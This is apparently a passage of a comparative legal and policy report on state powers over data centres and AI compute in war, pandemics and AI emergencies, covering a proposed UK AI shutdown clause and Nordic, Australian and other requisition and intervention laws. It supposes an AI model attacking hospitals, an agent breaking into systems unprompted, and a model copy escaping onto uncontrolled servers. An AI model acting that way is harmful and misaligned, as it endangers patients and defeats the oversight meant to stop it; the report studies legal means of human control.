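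The clause would also have let the High Court confirm, vary or cancel what officials had required, and order compensation. But only companies against which officials had used the step-in power could have applied for this. An operator that promptly obeyed the original order could only have sought ordinary judicial review, so the clause arguably treated companies worse for obeying. A later draft could easily correct this.

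Even if MPs had accepted the clause, ministers could not have ordered a shutdown under it straight away. The clause only allowed regulations to create that power, so a government that had not yet made the regulations could not have used it in an emergency.

The Commons debated and passed the Bill on 16 June 2026 and sent it to the Lords the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. New clause 12 evidently did not pass, since peers were asking for a similar power less than three months later. The government had the votes to defeat most amendments it opposed. A proposal to make it publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology lost by 255 votes to 77, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records.

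### The Lords, and what ministers offered instead

Lord Clement-Jones took up the idea of a shutdown clause in the Lords. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that by 7 September peers were calling on the government for emergency powers, including an "AI kill switch". Some peers also wanted statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

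Ministers had been resisting clauses about AI since the winter. In the Commons committee in February, the minister opposed amendments on reporting AI risks because he thought naming AI would give undue priority to one source of danger. He called the Bill "technology-agnostic" and said the government was dealing with AI risks mainly at the point of use, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. The argument is reasonable for incident reports, which should cover a failure whatever its cause. It is less persuasive against a shutdown power, because an emergency may require officials to stop a particular kind of system, and someone has to work out beforehand how to do it.

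On 12 October the AI minister told Parliament that the government was considering how the Bill could better protect against AI cyber-attacks and loss of control (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He also announced work on a plan for responding when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, cause serious harm. He said the government would need to find out quickly what had gone wrong and contain it, but he did not ask for a legal power to switch anything off.

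Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, complained in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power" and no timetable. A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed an amendment that would create a power, but not one to shut anything down. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry.

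Commentators disagreed about how far the amendment went. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Miller, who works for the technology firm HelmGuard, thought it was too narrow. He said the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but leaves companies to report near misses voluntarily, if at all.

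Both criticisms can be true, because a power can apply to companies worldwide but be available only after something has gone wrong. At the hypothetical site, the power might help officials learn why a model had attacked a hospital, but they would need another law to stop the model.

When MPs debated the Bill in late November, Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the new clause would capture. According to Miller, the minister said he might have to write to her. This is discouraging because those using the power may have to decide within hours whether an incident qualifies.

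### Would a national switch work?

Supporters of a shutdown power want the government to have a lawful last resort. Without one, ministers facing an AI emergency would have to rely on a broad reading of clause 43, prepare emergency regulations or ask the company to cooperate. Asking would often be enough, since few laboratories would want to keep running a model that was attacking hospitals, but the company might disagree about the danger or take too long to find the person who could authorise a shutdown.

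The attacks of late 2026 strengthened their case. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that attackers had probably used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. These figures show that such attacks were becoming more common, but not that a British shutdown order would have stopped any of them, because that depends on where the models were running. The department took some of its own services offline as a precaution, which required no new law.

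One of opponents' main objections is that a British switch cannot stop a model in another country. Lake sponsored new clause 12 but made much the same point when he called for international rules because AI systems "do not respect national borders". Burnham was also seeking an international agreement that would let people step in when AI systems went wrong. Kelly reports a related criticism, that a kill switch leaves Britain as dependent on foreign technology as before.

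The other objection is that a shutdown would halt unrelated services. The seriousness of this objection depends on who receives the order, as the hypothetical site shows.

| Who receives the order | Most likely legal route | What it could stop | What else would be affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data-centre firm | Clause 43, or new clause 12 had it passed | Power to a hall or to the whole building | Every customer using that hall or building |
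| US cloud company | Clause 43, if its own systems are compromised | The laboratory's work on those servers | Services that depend on that work |
| US laboratory | Clause 43, after regulations name it | The model wherever the laboratory runs it, including abroad | The model's users around the world |
| British companies that use the model | A vendor-related direction | Their own use of it | Services they have built on it |

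New clause 12 would have imposed its equipment and training requirements on the local firm, the first company in the table, which has the least precise way of stopping a model. It can cut the electricity, but it probably cannot tell which servers are running the dangerous model, let alone stop that model without also shutting down a hospital's records system. The cloud company can identify those servers and stop only the dangerous model. A better clause would require both companies to take part in the exercises, and would make ministers try the narrower order to the cloud company first unless there was no time.

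The objection about models abroad is harder to answer through legislative drafting. Only the laboratory can withdraw its model everywhere, and a British order to do so would depend on the laboratory's goodwill or the US government's support. If a copy had escaped onto servers that no authority controlled, even the laboratory could not be sure of stopping it. An off switch would still be useful when the dangerous system was running in Britain, which will happen more often if the country attracts the data centres it hopes for.

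On balance, the case for a narrow power is good. The power's main benefits would be the exercises and authority over a data centre whose own systems were working normally. Sobel's clause needed more work, especially on unreleased models and the rights of companies that obey, but these are drafting faults. The risk to foreign investors seems modest if the law requires a catastrophic risk and applies equally to British owners.

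### Why a shutdown order would not let ministers use the chips

A shutdown order would leave the servers with the US cloud company, which could sell or move them unless another rule prevented it. Officials would need separate legal authority to load the Ministry of Defence's software onto the idle machines, because doing so would interfere with the company's property.

Baroness Lloyd's amendments would state that a clause 43 direction must aim to eliminate, reduce or mitigate the national security risk that justified it. Courts can quash a decision that uses a statutory power for another purpose. A minister who declared a compromise at the site mainly to obtain its computing capacity would risk having the direction quashed, particularly if emails about the capacity were disclosed in court.

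New clause 12 came closer to a requisition power, because it would have let officials enter a site and do anything "necessary to control the risk". They might have ended up in possession of a working data centre during a national crisis, with other departments asking for computing time. Even then, they would have had authority only to close the site and make it safe. Ministers would still have needed emergency regulations to requisition the chips for the health service, and a new explanation of why that was necessary.

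## What can Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark take in war or crisis?

Norwegian ministers who wanted to take the hypothetical site's 20,000 chips would have more laws to choose from than British ministers. Norway's parliament, the Storting, has passed separate laws for the armed forces, civil protection and supply crises, rather than a single emergency statute like Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act. Since January 2025, Norway has also had rules written for data centres. The choice of law determines who can sign the order, whether staff must stay at work and how the owner gets paid.

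Sweden, Finland and Denmark can also take private property in a war. The four countries differ more in what they allow in peacetime, when a pandemic or an AI emergency would probably begin.

### Norway's emergency laws

Norway's emergency laws grew out of the German invasion of 9 April 1940. The Storting met at Elverum that day and gave the government the powers it later used in exile in London. Beredskapslovutvalget's *Beredskapslovgivningen i lys av endrede forsvars- og sikkerhetspolitiske rammebetingelser* (1995), an official committee's review of the emergency laws, explains that after the war the authorities doubted whether the Storting could meet in time if another war came, so they wanted the powers in law beforehand.

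The broadest law here is Norway's emergency preparedness act of 15 December 1950. It lets the government, formally acting as the King, make rules with the force of law when war or a threat to national security makes delay dangerous, and those rules can depart from existing statutes. The government's original bill also let it demand movable property of any kind, electricity and the use of land for important public interests, with full compensation for owners unless the authorities set other terms. Critics worried that ministers would gain too much power too early in a crisis, and the Storting removed the bill's chapters on treason courts, press control and detention.

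The military requisition act of 29 June 1951 has a narrower purpose. The armed forces can requisition only after the King in Council (the government meeting formally with the monarch) authorises it. They can then take cars, boats, houses, machines and factories, and demand labour and production services, according to an information sheet from Forsvaret, the Norwegian armed forces. The 1995 committee expected governments to authorise requisition only when ordinary purchases, commercial agreements and the forces' own stocks no longer met the forces' needs.

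Norway's business preparedness act of 2011, which replaced a supply act of 1956, is meant to secure access to goods and services in supply crises and to share them out by priority. The trade ministry (Nærings- og handelsdepartementet) explained in *Ny lov om næringsrettede beredskapstiltak ved forsyningskriser til erstatning for forsyningsloven* that the old act let the government order a firm to serve a particular customer and put that work ahead of the firm's existing contracts. Such an order would suit computing capacity well, because the company would run the state's jobs before anyone else's.

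The drafters of the 1956 act had goods in mind. Before the year 2000, officials feared that the date change would stop heart-lung machines in some hospitals, which raised the question of whether the act would let them intervene. The ministry doubted that the act covered services with no direct link to the supply of goods. It proposed a new law covering both goods and services, which matters here because computing time is a service.

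Norway's Civil Protection Act of 2010 would matter most outside a war. It replaced a 1953 civil defence act that dealt mainly with wartime, and it also covers natural disasters, terrorism and other peacetime dangers.

### How early could Norway act?

The 1950 and 1951 acts depend on much the same conditions. The country must be at war, war must threaten, or Norway's independence or security must be in danger. The justice ministry's consultation paper, *Høringsnotat om endringer i sivilbeskyttelsesloven*, describes danger to independence or security as a situation that threatens national security interests. This mainly means war and security crises, but the ministry thinks other threats to society can occasionally be serious enough. An AI system that was disabling hospitals and banks across Norway might therefore qualify even if no foreign state was behind it.

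Beredskapslovutvalget concluded that politicians would have wide freedom, within the constitution, to judge whether the conditions for using the emergency laws were met. It thought the laws had to be usable in a crisis where Norway had called up units and allied reinforcements had landed, but the country was still, in practice, at peace. Britain's defence reviewers worried about a similar tense period, and Norwegian law gives ministers a much better basis for acting in it. The committee also cautioned that, for political reasons, ministers might not want to declare the conditions met if the situation was unclear.

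An attack on another country could also be enough for Norway to use these laws. The committee thought Norway could not use them to support its forces abroad while its own region was peaceful, except when other NATO countries were in danger of attack. It also noted that Norway's support for arriving allied forces includes goods and services requisitioned in advance. Chips that Norway requisitioned from an American company could therefore be used to support American troops.

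### Taking buildings, chips and electricity

Chapter VII of the Civil Protection Act has the most detailed property rules. Under section 25, as set out in Lovdata's *Civil Protection and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2010), the justice ministry can demand ownership or use of land and buildings, movable property of any kind, rights, and electrical power. It can alter property it has taken for use. It can also let others make such demands and require them to cover the cost, so a health authority or a Norwegian cloud company could become the requisitioning party.

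The act protects the building better than the chips. The ministry can take ownership of land and buildings only if temporary use would not achieve its purpose. Section 25 sets no such condition for movable property, although the ministry must still need the property it takes. The local firm at the hypothetical site could therefore expect to get its data hall back, while the US cloud company would have a weaker argument for the return of its servers.

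The word "rights" may also let Norway take over a tenant's contract to use computing capacity, rather than the hardware itself. Such a contract looks like a right, much as shipbuilding contracts did in the award that Norwegian shipowners won against the United States in 1922, and model weights might count too. If Norway took over Microsoft's right to use chips at Narvik, Nscale would keep its hardware and could go on running it for a different customer. That would avoid much of the trouble of taking over unfamiliar hardware. Microsoft would still have to hand over or wipe whatever it was running there, and Norway might lose the use of Microsoft's management software.

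Norwegian law deals separately with inventions. Section 70 of the Patents Act, reproduced in WIPO's *Legislative Implementation of Flexibilities*, lets the government transfer the right to an invention to itself or somebody else because of war, danger of war or a related crisis, but it must pay for the right. This could help if the state needed a patented method to keep a seized site working. However, AI developers normally protect their weights through secrecy, and a patent licence would not give the state the files.

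The procedure is quick. The ministry makes a written demand and gives a receipt for what it takes. It can require the owner to hand the property over immediately, before compensation is set or paid, and can call on the police for help. Chapter VII has no equivalent of the 30-day limit on British emergency regulations, and the Storting does not have to vote on each requisition.

If the ministry and the owner cannot agree on a price, an assessment under a 1917 act on expropriation cases sets it. The ministry can also set standard rates for premises, electricity, goods and other movable property. The US cloud company might worry more about another provision, which lets the ministry issue compensation regulations after a requisition and apply them to that requisition. Norway's constitution requires full compensation when the state takes property for public use, which should limit how far those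 regulations could lower the price.

### Letters to owners in peacetime

A preparatory requisition is a peacetime notice to an owner that the state may take named property in a war. AFP's *Norway preparing for property requisitions in wartime* (2026) reported that the armed forces were issuing around 13,500 for 2026, covering homes, vehicles, boats and machinery. Each is valid for a year, and about two-thirds were renewals.

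The notices reach owners through the state's Altinn portal or Digipost, a digital mailbox, and explain what they must do if war comes. They have no practical effect in peacetime. Forsvaret argues that the system makes economic sense because it would otherwise have to buy and store extra equipment. In recent years it has simplified and digitised the process and resumed routine requisition planning.

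Neither the reported announcement nor the information sheet mentions data centres. This is only weak evidence that no data centre has received a notice, because both name only broad types of property and the individual notices go to the owners. A data centre could count as a factory full of machines, and its computing time as a production service. But the forces would also need to know how to use it. Any competent driver can use a lorry, but a notice for 20,000 chips would be of little use without a plan for passwords, software and the tenants' data.

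Yearly notices also work less well for data centres than for houses. At Narvik, a notice sent in January 2026 would have been out of date by March, when the ownership changed. Annual renewal might be too slow, so the armed forces would do better to require owners to report changes as they happen.

The Civil Protection Act allows much more preparation than a letter. Under section 26, the authorities can:

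- identify buildings and equipment that owners would have to give up;
- order the owner or user of equipment to have it ready at a particular place in specified circumstances;
- demand information and inspect the property, normally without paying for the trouble;
- improve or alter the property so that it suits its intended emergency use.

British officials have no comparable right to prepare a private data centre. Norwegian officials could visit the hypothetical site, list the machines and find out which company controlled each layer. They could perhaps also install a separate network connection for government use. Demanding administrator passwords in peacetime would be more contentious, because live passwords would expose every customer on the system. The duty to provide information is broad, but the company could reasonably argue that handing over passwords goes beyond providing information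 about the property.

The 1951 act also lets the authorities order trial production in peacetime of goods that the armed forces need. This power does not fit a data centre neatly, because running a military program produces a service rather than goods. Still, a weekend's test on a few hundred chips would reveal more about whether the state could use the site than correspondence would.

### The data-centre rules

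Section 2-9 of the data-centre regulations, the power of direction described at the start of this report, has been in force since 1 January 2025. The Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom) holds this power. The section does not require war or a threat to national security, so a pandemic or a severe cyber-attack could be enough. It does not give the state any computing capacity. Nkom could order the hypothetical site to keep working without help from abroad, but it would need another law to make the site work for the health ministry.

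The local firm could comply fairly easily because its technicians already live nearby. The US cloud company, if it counts as an operator at all, would find it hard because its administrators are in the United States. It would need trained replacements in Norway and management software that could run without contact with its American systems, and it could not create either during an emergency. The order therefore depends on earlier preparation, and a regulator that wanted to rely on section 2-9 would need operators to practise running in isolation.

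The Norwegian Government's plans go beyond this rule. It treats the capacity to store and process data within Norway as a fundamental national function, a category that can bring a company under the Security Act. The act already covers some data centres, and officials will assess more. The government also says the new Electronic Communications Act will ensure that organisations critical to society get priority where necessary. It intends to change the energy law so that users important to national security can move ahead in the queue for a grid connection.

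The government also wants operators to keep up-to-date names and contact details for the companies that rent from them, and to disclose these under certain conditions to Nkom, the police and the security services. This would help officials keep track of tenants at a site like Narvik, but would not necessarily reveal the tenants' own customers.

The Norwegian government goes further than the present rules in demanding that the Total Defence have capacity under national technical and legal control in peace, crisis and war. It also calls for "authorised personnel and central government oversight". Norwegian law already gives the state legal control over a foreign-owned site on its territory, at least in the sense that its courts and police can reach the building. Technical control is harder because it requires state-cleared people with working access to systems that an American company may run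 from abroad.

Norway may prefer to build or buy that control rather than requisition it. Telenor, Hafslund and HitecVision are investing in Skygard, a company that plans three data centres around Oslo, designed for AI and for cloud services that Norwegians own and operate. The government says the state needs access to both its own data centres and commercial ones. If the state had enough capacity of this kind, ministers would find it harder to show that they needed anyone else's, though Skygard is unlikely to have as many chips as the largest AI sites.

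The policy also gives Norway a reason for restraint. The government notes that allied countries may want to run their own critical data services from Norway, just as Norway wants to be able to move its services abroad at short notice. Allies will only run services there if they trust Norway. Seizing an American company's servers, even lawfully and for payment, would damage that trust when Norway most needed its allies.

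### Can Norway make people help?

The Norwegian state gained a power over staff on 1 July 2025, when a new chapter of the Civil Protection Act came into force. The government had followed a defence commission's advice that the authorities should be able to oblige citizens and businesses to assist in a security crisis or war. The King in Council decides when the chapter applies. The justice ministry had consulted on a trigger that included danger to the country's security, but the version on Lovdata requires war, a threat of war or danger to the country's independence, so an AI emergency would have to be extreme to meet that test.

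Regulations under the chapter can stop people leaving their jobs, suspend strikes and change working hours. They can also require people aged 18 to 72 to stay in a job or take a new one. British emergency regulations cannot ban strikes, so Norway could do more to keep a data centre staffed. Each set of regulations must be necessary and proportionate, and can last up to three months. The government must tell the Storting at least 48 hours before the rules take effect, unless delay would be dangerous.

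The state can compel work only from Norwegian citizens and others with a connection to Norway. That would easily include the technicians at the hypothetical site. An American engineer who had settled in Oslo would probably qualify too, but her colleague in California would not. The act also forbids the state to compel anyone to do work that international law treats as direct participation in hostilities. The state could therefore order a technician to repair the cooling system, but it might not be able to order one to operate a model that chose artillery targets.

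Norwegian authorities can use regulations to name people for particular posts in advance and require them to attend short courses and exercises. They could do this with a small group of data-centre technicians and Norwegian cloud engineers, who would learn the site before it was needed. This may be Norway's most useful power over compute, because a requisition order for machines does not provide people with experience of running them.

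Outside a war or the threat of one, the state can demand much less. Under section 5 of the Civil Protection Act, the leader of a Civil Defence operation can require anyone to help, provide information or make property available when there is acute danger to life, health, the environment or property. The help must protect life, or assets worth more than those it puts at risk, and the Civil Defence must be unable to manage alone. The drafters probably had floods and fires in mind. The section might cover a technician's help in disconnecting a dangerous server, but it is unlikely to cover a three-month posting to run vaccine software.

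### The Norwegian rules at the hypothetical site

In a war, the armed forces could legally obtain most of what they needed. After a decision by the King in Council, they could use the 1951 act to requisition the hall and the servers as buildings and machines, and order the local firm to keep providing its services. Regulations on compulsory work could keep the technicians at the site. If the US cloud company had a subsidiary and staff in Norway, they too would have to comply.

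The forces would still lack the keys to the laboratory's model. If the American companies also withheld administrator access, the forces would have to wipe the servers and install their own software. That could be worthwhile in a long war, but in the opening days a contract with a willing supplier would be much more useful.

The law is less clear for a pandemic. One purpose of the Civil Protection Act is to protect life and health in peacetime incidents, which include pandemics. But section 25 allows requisition only as far as the ministry needs it to carry out the act's provisions, and most of those concern the Civil Defence, evacuation, shelters and local emergency planning. The US cloud company could argue that designing a vaccine falls under none of these. The ministry would answer that the Civil Defence's task is to protect civilians and that the act's list of the Civil Defence's duties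 is only illustrative.

The ministry's argument is reasonable, though a court might find it strained. The 2011 act looks like a better choice, because a shortage of computing time for vaccine research is a shortage of an important service. An order to put health work first would also disrupt the site less than a requisition, because the cloud company would keep control of its servers and could move its other customers elsewhere.

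In an AI emergency, ministers who wanted to stop the chips might turn to section 34 of Norway's Civil Protection Act. It lets the supervisory authority suspend a business's activity immediately when danger is imminent, without first giving an order. This resembles the shutdown power that British MPs failed to obtain, but it exists to enforce duties under the act. One of those duties is to take "self-protection" measures, which the act defines as those that people or businesses take for their own property or business. That definition would cover a data centre whose systems were about to fail. It would fit poorly if the data centre was running normally while the model attacked hospitals elsewhere, and Norwegian officials would then have much the same difficulty as British ministers using clause 43.

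If hospitals or homes were short of electricity, the ministry could also requisition the site's supply for them, which would stop the chips. Requisitioning electricity only to stop the chips would be more doubtful, because the ministry would have to connect the requisition to a task under the act. In a crisis serious enough to endanger national security, rules under the 1950 act would be a safer basis for a shutdown order. They can cover public order, public health and the protection of property, and can override ordinary legislation.

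The penalties are mostly financial. The authorities can fine a company that refuses to surrender property or ignores an order to prepare it, and can add a charge for each day, week or month of delay. As in Britain, these sums may not deter a large cloud company. The police's power to carry out the requisition matters more for obtaining the machines, but it does not help obtain a password.

### Sweden

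Sweden's main law on requisition is the förfogandelag, the 1978 act on the disposal of property. It applies when Sweden is at war, and the government can also activate it when war threatens or when a war abroad creates exceptional conditions. The government or an authority it chooses can then take property or the use of it, and can require owners of industrial plant and transport to provide services.

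The state must need the property for the country's total defence or for civilian supplies, and be unable to obtain it in time by other means. Swedish lawmakers applied this principle as early as 1942, when they limited military requisition to essential needs that purchase or hire could not meet quickly enough. The US cloud company could therefore defend itself best by offering to rent the chips to the state on reasonable terms.

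Because the act is tied to war, it is a poor tool for a pandemic or an AI emergency unrelated to war. But the war need not involve Sweden. If fighting around Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from, cut off Europe's supply, Sweden's government might be able to activate the act because of the shortage at home, even if nobody had threatened Sweden.

Sweden's duty to help is among the widest. Everyone aged 16 to 70 who lives in the country has a total defence duty, including foreign citizens such as an American engineer living in Stockholm. At times of heightened alert, the government can order people to stay in their ordinary jobs. The state pays for what it takes, using official rates or valuation boards where necessary, and the constitution guarantees full compensation to people who have to give up their property.

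### Finland

Finland's Emergency Powers Act of 2011 covers peacetime crises more clearly. Its emergency conditions include armed attack, serious threats to the economy, major accidents and dangerous epidemics. A 2022 amendment added hybrid threats, which combine means such as sabotage and cyber-attacks, and mentioned threats to the information systems that vital services depend on. A large AI-driven attack on payments or hospitals would fairly clearly fit this definition, whoever or whatever was responsible.

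The government and the president must first establish that emergency conditions exist. The government then issues a decree to activate particular powers for up to six months, and Parliament decides whether the decree stays in force. Ministers may use these powers only if their ordinary powers are inadequate. Finland used the act during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, so its officials have experience with it that British officials lack with Part 2.

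The act gives powers sector by sector. Its chapter on electronic information and communications systems lets the transport and communications ministry issue binding orders to keep networks and services working. The chapter is aimed mainly at telecoms companies, so the network connection at the hypothetical site is a more natural target than a laboratory's rented chips. An order to prioritise government traffic would be easier to justify than an order to hand over the servers. For a military takeover in a war, the State of Defence Act of 1991 would probably be more useful.

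In the most serious emergencies, Finland can also activate a general duty to work for residents between 18 and 67. Its constitution requires full compensation for expropriation. How much the state must pay for temporary use may be a separate question, since the owner keeps the property. The justice ministry began a complete overhaul of the Emergency Powers Act in 2022, which would be the obvious time to decide whether the chapter on information systems should cover data centres.

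### Denmark

Denmark's constitution lets the state take property only when the public good requires it, under a statute, and for full compensation. Lawyers read "property" broadly, so a foreign company's servers would be protected as well as its buildings. Even after declaring an emergency, Danish ministers would need a law that covered the hypothetical site before they could seize it.

In Denmark, responsibility for civil preparedness is divided among individual ministers. The 1959 bill *Forslag til Lov om det civile beredskab*, printed in the parliamentary record Folketingstidende, proposed that each minister plan and take the necessary measures in their own field. Its aims included using the country's production, transport and communications in wartime and securing supplies of every kind. Denmark's current emergency management act keeps this division of planning and covers disasters as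 well as acts of war.

The ministers responsible for defence, health, energy and digital affairs might all want the same 20,000 chips in a data centre, and the law does not clearly put any one of them in charge of computing capacity. Danish officials have been drafting rules on the armed forces' control of property in war and other extraordinary conditions, which suggests that they consider the existing powers insufficient for a modern war.

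### The four countries compared

| | Norway | Sweden | Finland | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the power | War, threat of war, or danger to independence or security; peacetime incidents under the Civil Protection Act | War; by government decision, threat of war or exceptional conditions caused by war | Listed emergencies, including attack, epidemics and hybrid threats | Depends on the statute; emergency law covers disasters and acts of war |
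| Who uses it | Armed forces, after a decision by the King in Council; justice ministry for civil protection; Nkom for data centres | The government or an authority it chooses | The ministry responsible for each sector, after a decree that Parliament reviews | Each minister in their own field |
| What it covers | Buildings, movable property, rights, electricity and services | Property, or the use of it, and services from owners of plant and transport | Sector powers, including orders about communications networks and services | Property that a statute allows the state to take |
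| Whether owners and staff must help | Yes; compulsory work for ages 18 to 72 if war or danger to independence | Yes; total defence duty for residents aged 16 to 70 | Yes, within the powers activated; work duty for residents aged 18 to 67 in the gravest cases | Depends on the sector and the statute |
| How the state sets compensation | Agreement, official assessment or standard rates | Official rates or valuation boards | Full compensation for expropriation; temporary use less certain | Full compensation under the constitution |

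## What can Australia, France, Germany and the European Union take or command?

During a cyber-attack, Australian intelligence officers can enter a private data centre and copy, alter or delete what is on its computers. No British or Nordic law sets out officials' powers over a computer system in such detail. But Australian law gives ministers much less power to use the chips for government work. French and German laws, by contrast, let the state take property or demand services, but barely define what officials may do once they are logged in. The European Union does not take anything itself, but in a crisis it can ask companies to serve some customers before others.

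### Which Australian data centres the law covers

Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* treats data storage and processing as a critical sector. A data centre is a "critical infrastructure asset", the category with the most duties, only if its operator knowingly uses it wholly or mainly to handle important data for Australian public bodies or other critical infrastructure. Important data include personal information about at least 20,000 people.

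If the hypothetical site were in Australia, it would probably fall outside this definition because its 20,000 chips run an American laboratory's model for all kinds of customers. The Minister for Home Affairs could bring it in through new rules or a private declaration. Before making a declaration, the Minister must normally give the operator 28 days to comment.

Part 3A of the Act, which deals with serious incidents, lets ministers act on any asset in a critical sector, even if that asset is not itself critical, when the incident affects a critical asset. One such sector includes every commercial data-processing service that uses computers, so the US cloud company's servers would qualify. If the laboratory's model attacked an Australian hospital with an intensive care unit, the hospital would be the critical asset and ministers could act at the data centre. British ministers would find this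 much harder under clause 43 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

The Act's definition of an asset also includes computer programs and data, so Australian officials could act on model weights without first settling whether they are property, a question British lawyers could dispute at length.

### Three powers in a serious incident

The Minister for Home Affairs decides personally whether to authorise the use of Part 3A, after an application from the department's secretary, its most senior official. The Minister must be satisfied that:

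- an incident has happened, is happening or is about to happen;
- it has affected, or is likely to affect, the availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality of a critical infrastructure asset;
- there is a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security;
- no existing regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

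The third condition does not apply if the incident relates to a national emergency that the government has formally declared. Each of the three powers also has its own tests.

| Power | What it allows | Main extra tests | Ministers who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-gathering direction | The secretary orders a company to provide information | It may help officials decide whether to use another power; proportionate and technically feasible | Home Affairs |
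| Action direction | The secretary orders a company to do something or stop doing it | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps; necessary, proportionate and technically feasible | Home Affairs |
| Intervention request | The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) acts on the computers itself | Cyber incidents only; an action direction would not work; the companies together are unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps | Home Affairs, Defence and the Prime Minister |

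**Information-gathering directions** come first because officials need to understand the asset. According to *Government assistance*, guidance from the government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, the information can cover an asset's vulnerabilities and its dependence on other systems. At the hypothetical site, officials could use a direction to find out which company controlled each layer. A company cannot refuse on the ground that its answer might incriminate it.

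**Action directions** come close to the shutdown power that British MPs failed to obtain. The secretary could order the US cloud company to disconnect the laboratory's servers or stop its model. The company would normally have 24 hours to comment on a draft, but the Minister can skip this consultation if the delay would defeat the direction's purpose. The Minister could not authorise a direction if the company was already doing everything reasonable to stop the attack.

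Disobeying an action direction is an offence unless the company took all reasonable steps to comply. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine or both, and the fine is well under a million Australian dollars even for a company. A cloud company might care more that it is not liable for damages for anything it does in good faith to comply. This protection would make it hard for the laboratory to sue the company in Australia for breaking their contract.

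**Intervention requests** let ASD, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber-security agency, step in directly. It can access and modify computers, copy or delete data, change how a machine works, disconnect it from a network or remove it from the building. Its staff can demand entry, information and help from the companies. If a company refuses entry, police can break down a door, but nobody may use force against a person.

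These staff could ask the US cloud company for its administrator passwords. The Act applies outside Australia and to foreign companies, so having the administrators in the United States would not excuse the company from complying. Enforcing that duty abroad would be as hard for Australia as for Britain or Norway.

An AI emergency could also expose a gap in the Act's definition of a cyber incident. The Act covers unauthorised access to computers, and access is unauthorised if "a person" is not entitled to cause it. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's system without anyone telling it to, the laboratory's lawyers might argue that no person had caused the access. The government would answer that somebody caused it by running the agent, and that the Act does not require anyone to identify that person. The government's argument is stronger, but it would be better to settle the question before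 an attack. The doubt affects intervention requests most, because the other two powers no longer require a cyber incident.

### The limits on Part 3A

An authorisation lasts up to 20 days. The Minister can issue another immediately, after considering how many have already been issued for the same incident and asset. Parliament does not vote on them, so an Australian intervention could continue more easily than a British requisition under 30-day emergency regulations.

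The exclusions protect outsiders more than the data centre's owner. Officials cannot use Part 3A to launch a cyber-attack on whoever caused the incident, and ASD cannot use it to intercept communications in breach of telecommunications law. If ASD removes a computer, it must return the computer as soon as practicable after the response no longer requires it or the request ends. The Act has no similar rule about data that ASD has copied.

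Oversight comes mainly from inside government and from Parliament. The Minister must send each authorisation to the intelligence agencies' independent watchdog within 48 hours, and the secretary must report to Parliament's intelligence committee on any incident in which officials used the powers. According to the law firm Lander & Rogers, a company cannot challenge the use of these powers under the main statute for reviewing government decisions. It could still go to the High Court, which has constitutional power to review ministers' decisions.

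All three powers originally applied only to cyber incidents. In November 2024, Parliament widened the first two through an amending Act with a schedule on managing the consequences of incidents (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as an extension "beyond cyber incidents", so a flood or physical sabotage can now justify an information or action direction. A Department of Home Affairs flowchart presents all three powers as responses to cyber incidents, but this is now accurate only for intervention requests.

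The secretary must publish yearly figures on how often the Minister has authorised each power. ASD has not taken over a company's computers this way in any well-known case, so American companies have no public track record for judging the risk from Australia's most intrusive power. The same is true of Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act.

### Could Australian ministers use the chips?

Part 3A is poorly suited to taking computing capacity. Anything that officials order or do under it must be a response to the incident, and the Act's examples are preventing the incident, reducing its effects on infrastructure and restoring what it has damaged. ASD can install a program only if it needs the program to analyse the system, so it would have no clear authority to load the defence ministry's software onto the chips and run it.

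An action direction allows the government to do more, particularly since 2024. If a flood destroyed the servers behind several hospitals' records, the secretary might direct the US cloud company to host those records on its own machines, because this would restore the hospitals' systems. The secretary could do so only if the company was unwilling or unable to take reasonable steps itself.

Vaccine design in a pandemic would be a harder case. The government could argue that a vaccine would relieve overcrowded hospitals and so reduce the incident's effect on critical infrastructure. But that reasoning would cover almost any useful work, and a court would probably want a closer connection.

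In a major war, ministers would probably ask Parliament for broader powers. During the Second World War, the National Security Act 1939 let the Australian government make regulations to take possession of property and businesses, much as Britain's Defence Regulations did. That Act lapsed after the war, and a new one would have to meet the constitution's requirement that the federal government acquire property on "just terms". Part 3A already reflects this rule, since the 2018 Act requires the government to pay reasonable compensation if it would otherwise acquire property on unjust terms.

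### Before an incident

Australia can do more in peacetime than Britain, at least for sites on its critical list. Where the registration rules apply, owners and operators must report their interests in a critical asset to the government and report any change within 30 days. A similar rule in Norway would have helped officials track changes of ownership at Narvik.

The Minister can also privately declare a critical asset to be a "system of national significance". The government can then order its operator to hold cyber exercises, assess weaknesses and, in some cases, install monitoring software that reports to ASD. These measures would help officials understand how a data centre works, though they are designed to defend it rather than hand it over.

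Section 32 of the Act separately lets the Minister direct a company when something it does or fails to do could prejudice security. This process is slow because the Minister needs an adverse assessment from the security service, must be satisfied that officials have tried to negotiate in good faith, and normally allows 28 days for comments. The Department of Home Affairs argued in a 2026 consultation paper that the government needs to act earlier against hidden dependencies and sabotage. The law firm Thomson Geer counts five measures under consideration, including a change to section 32.

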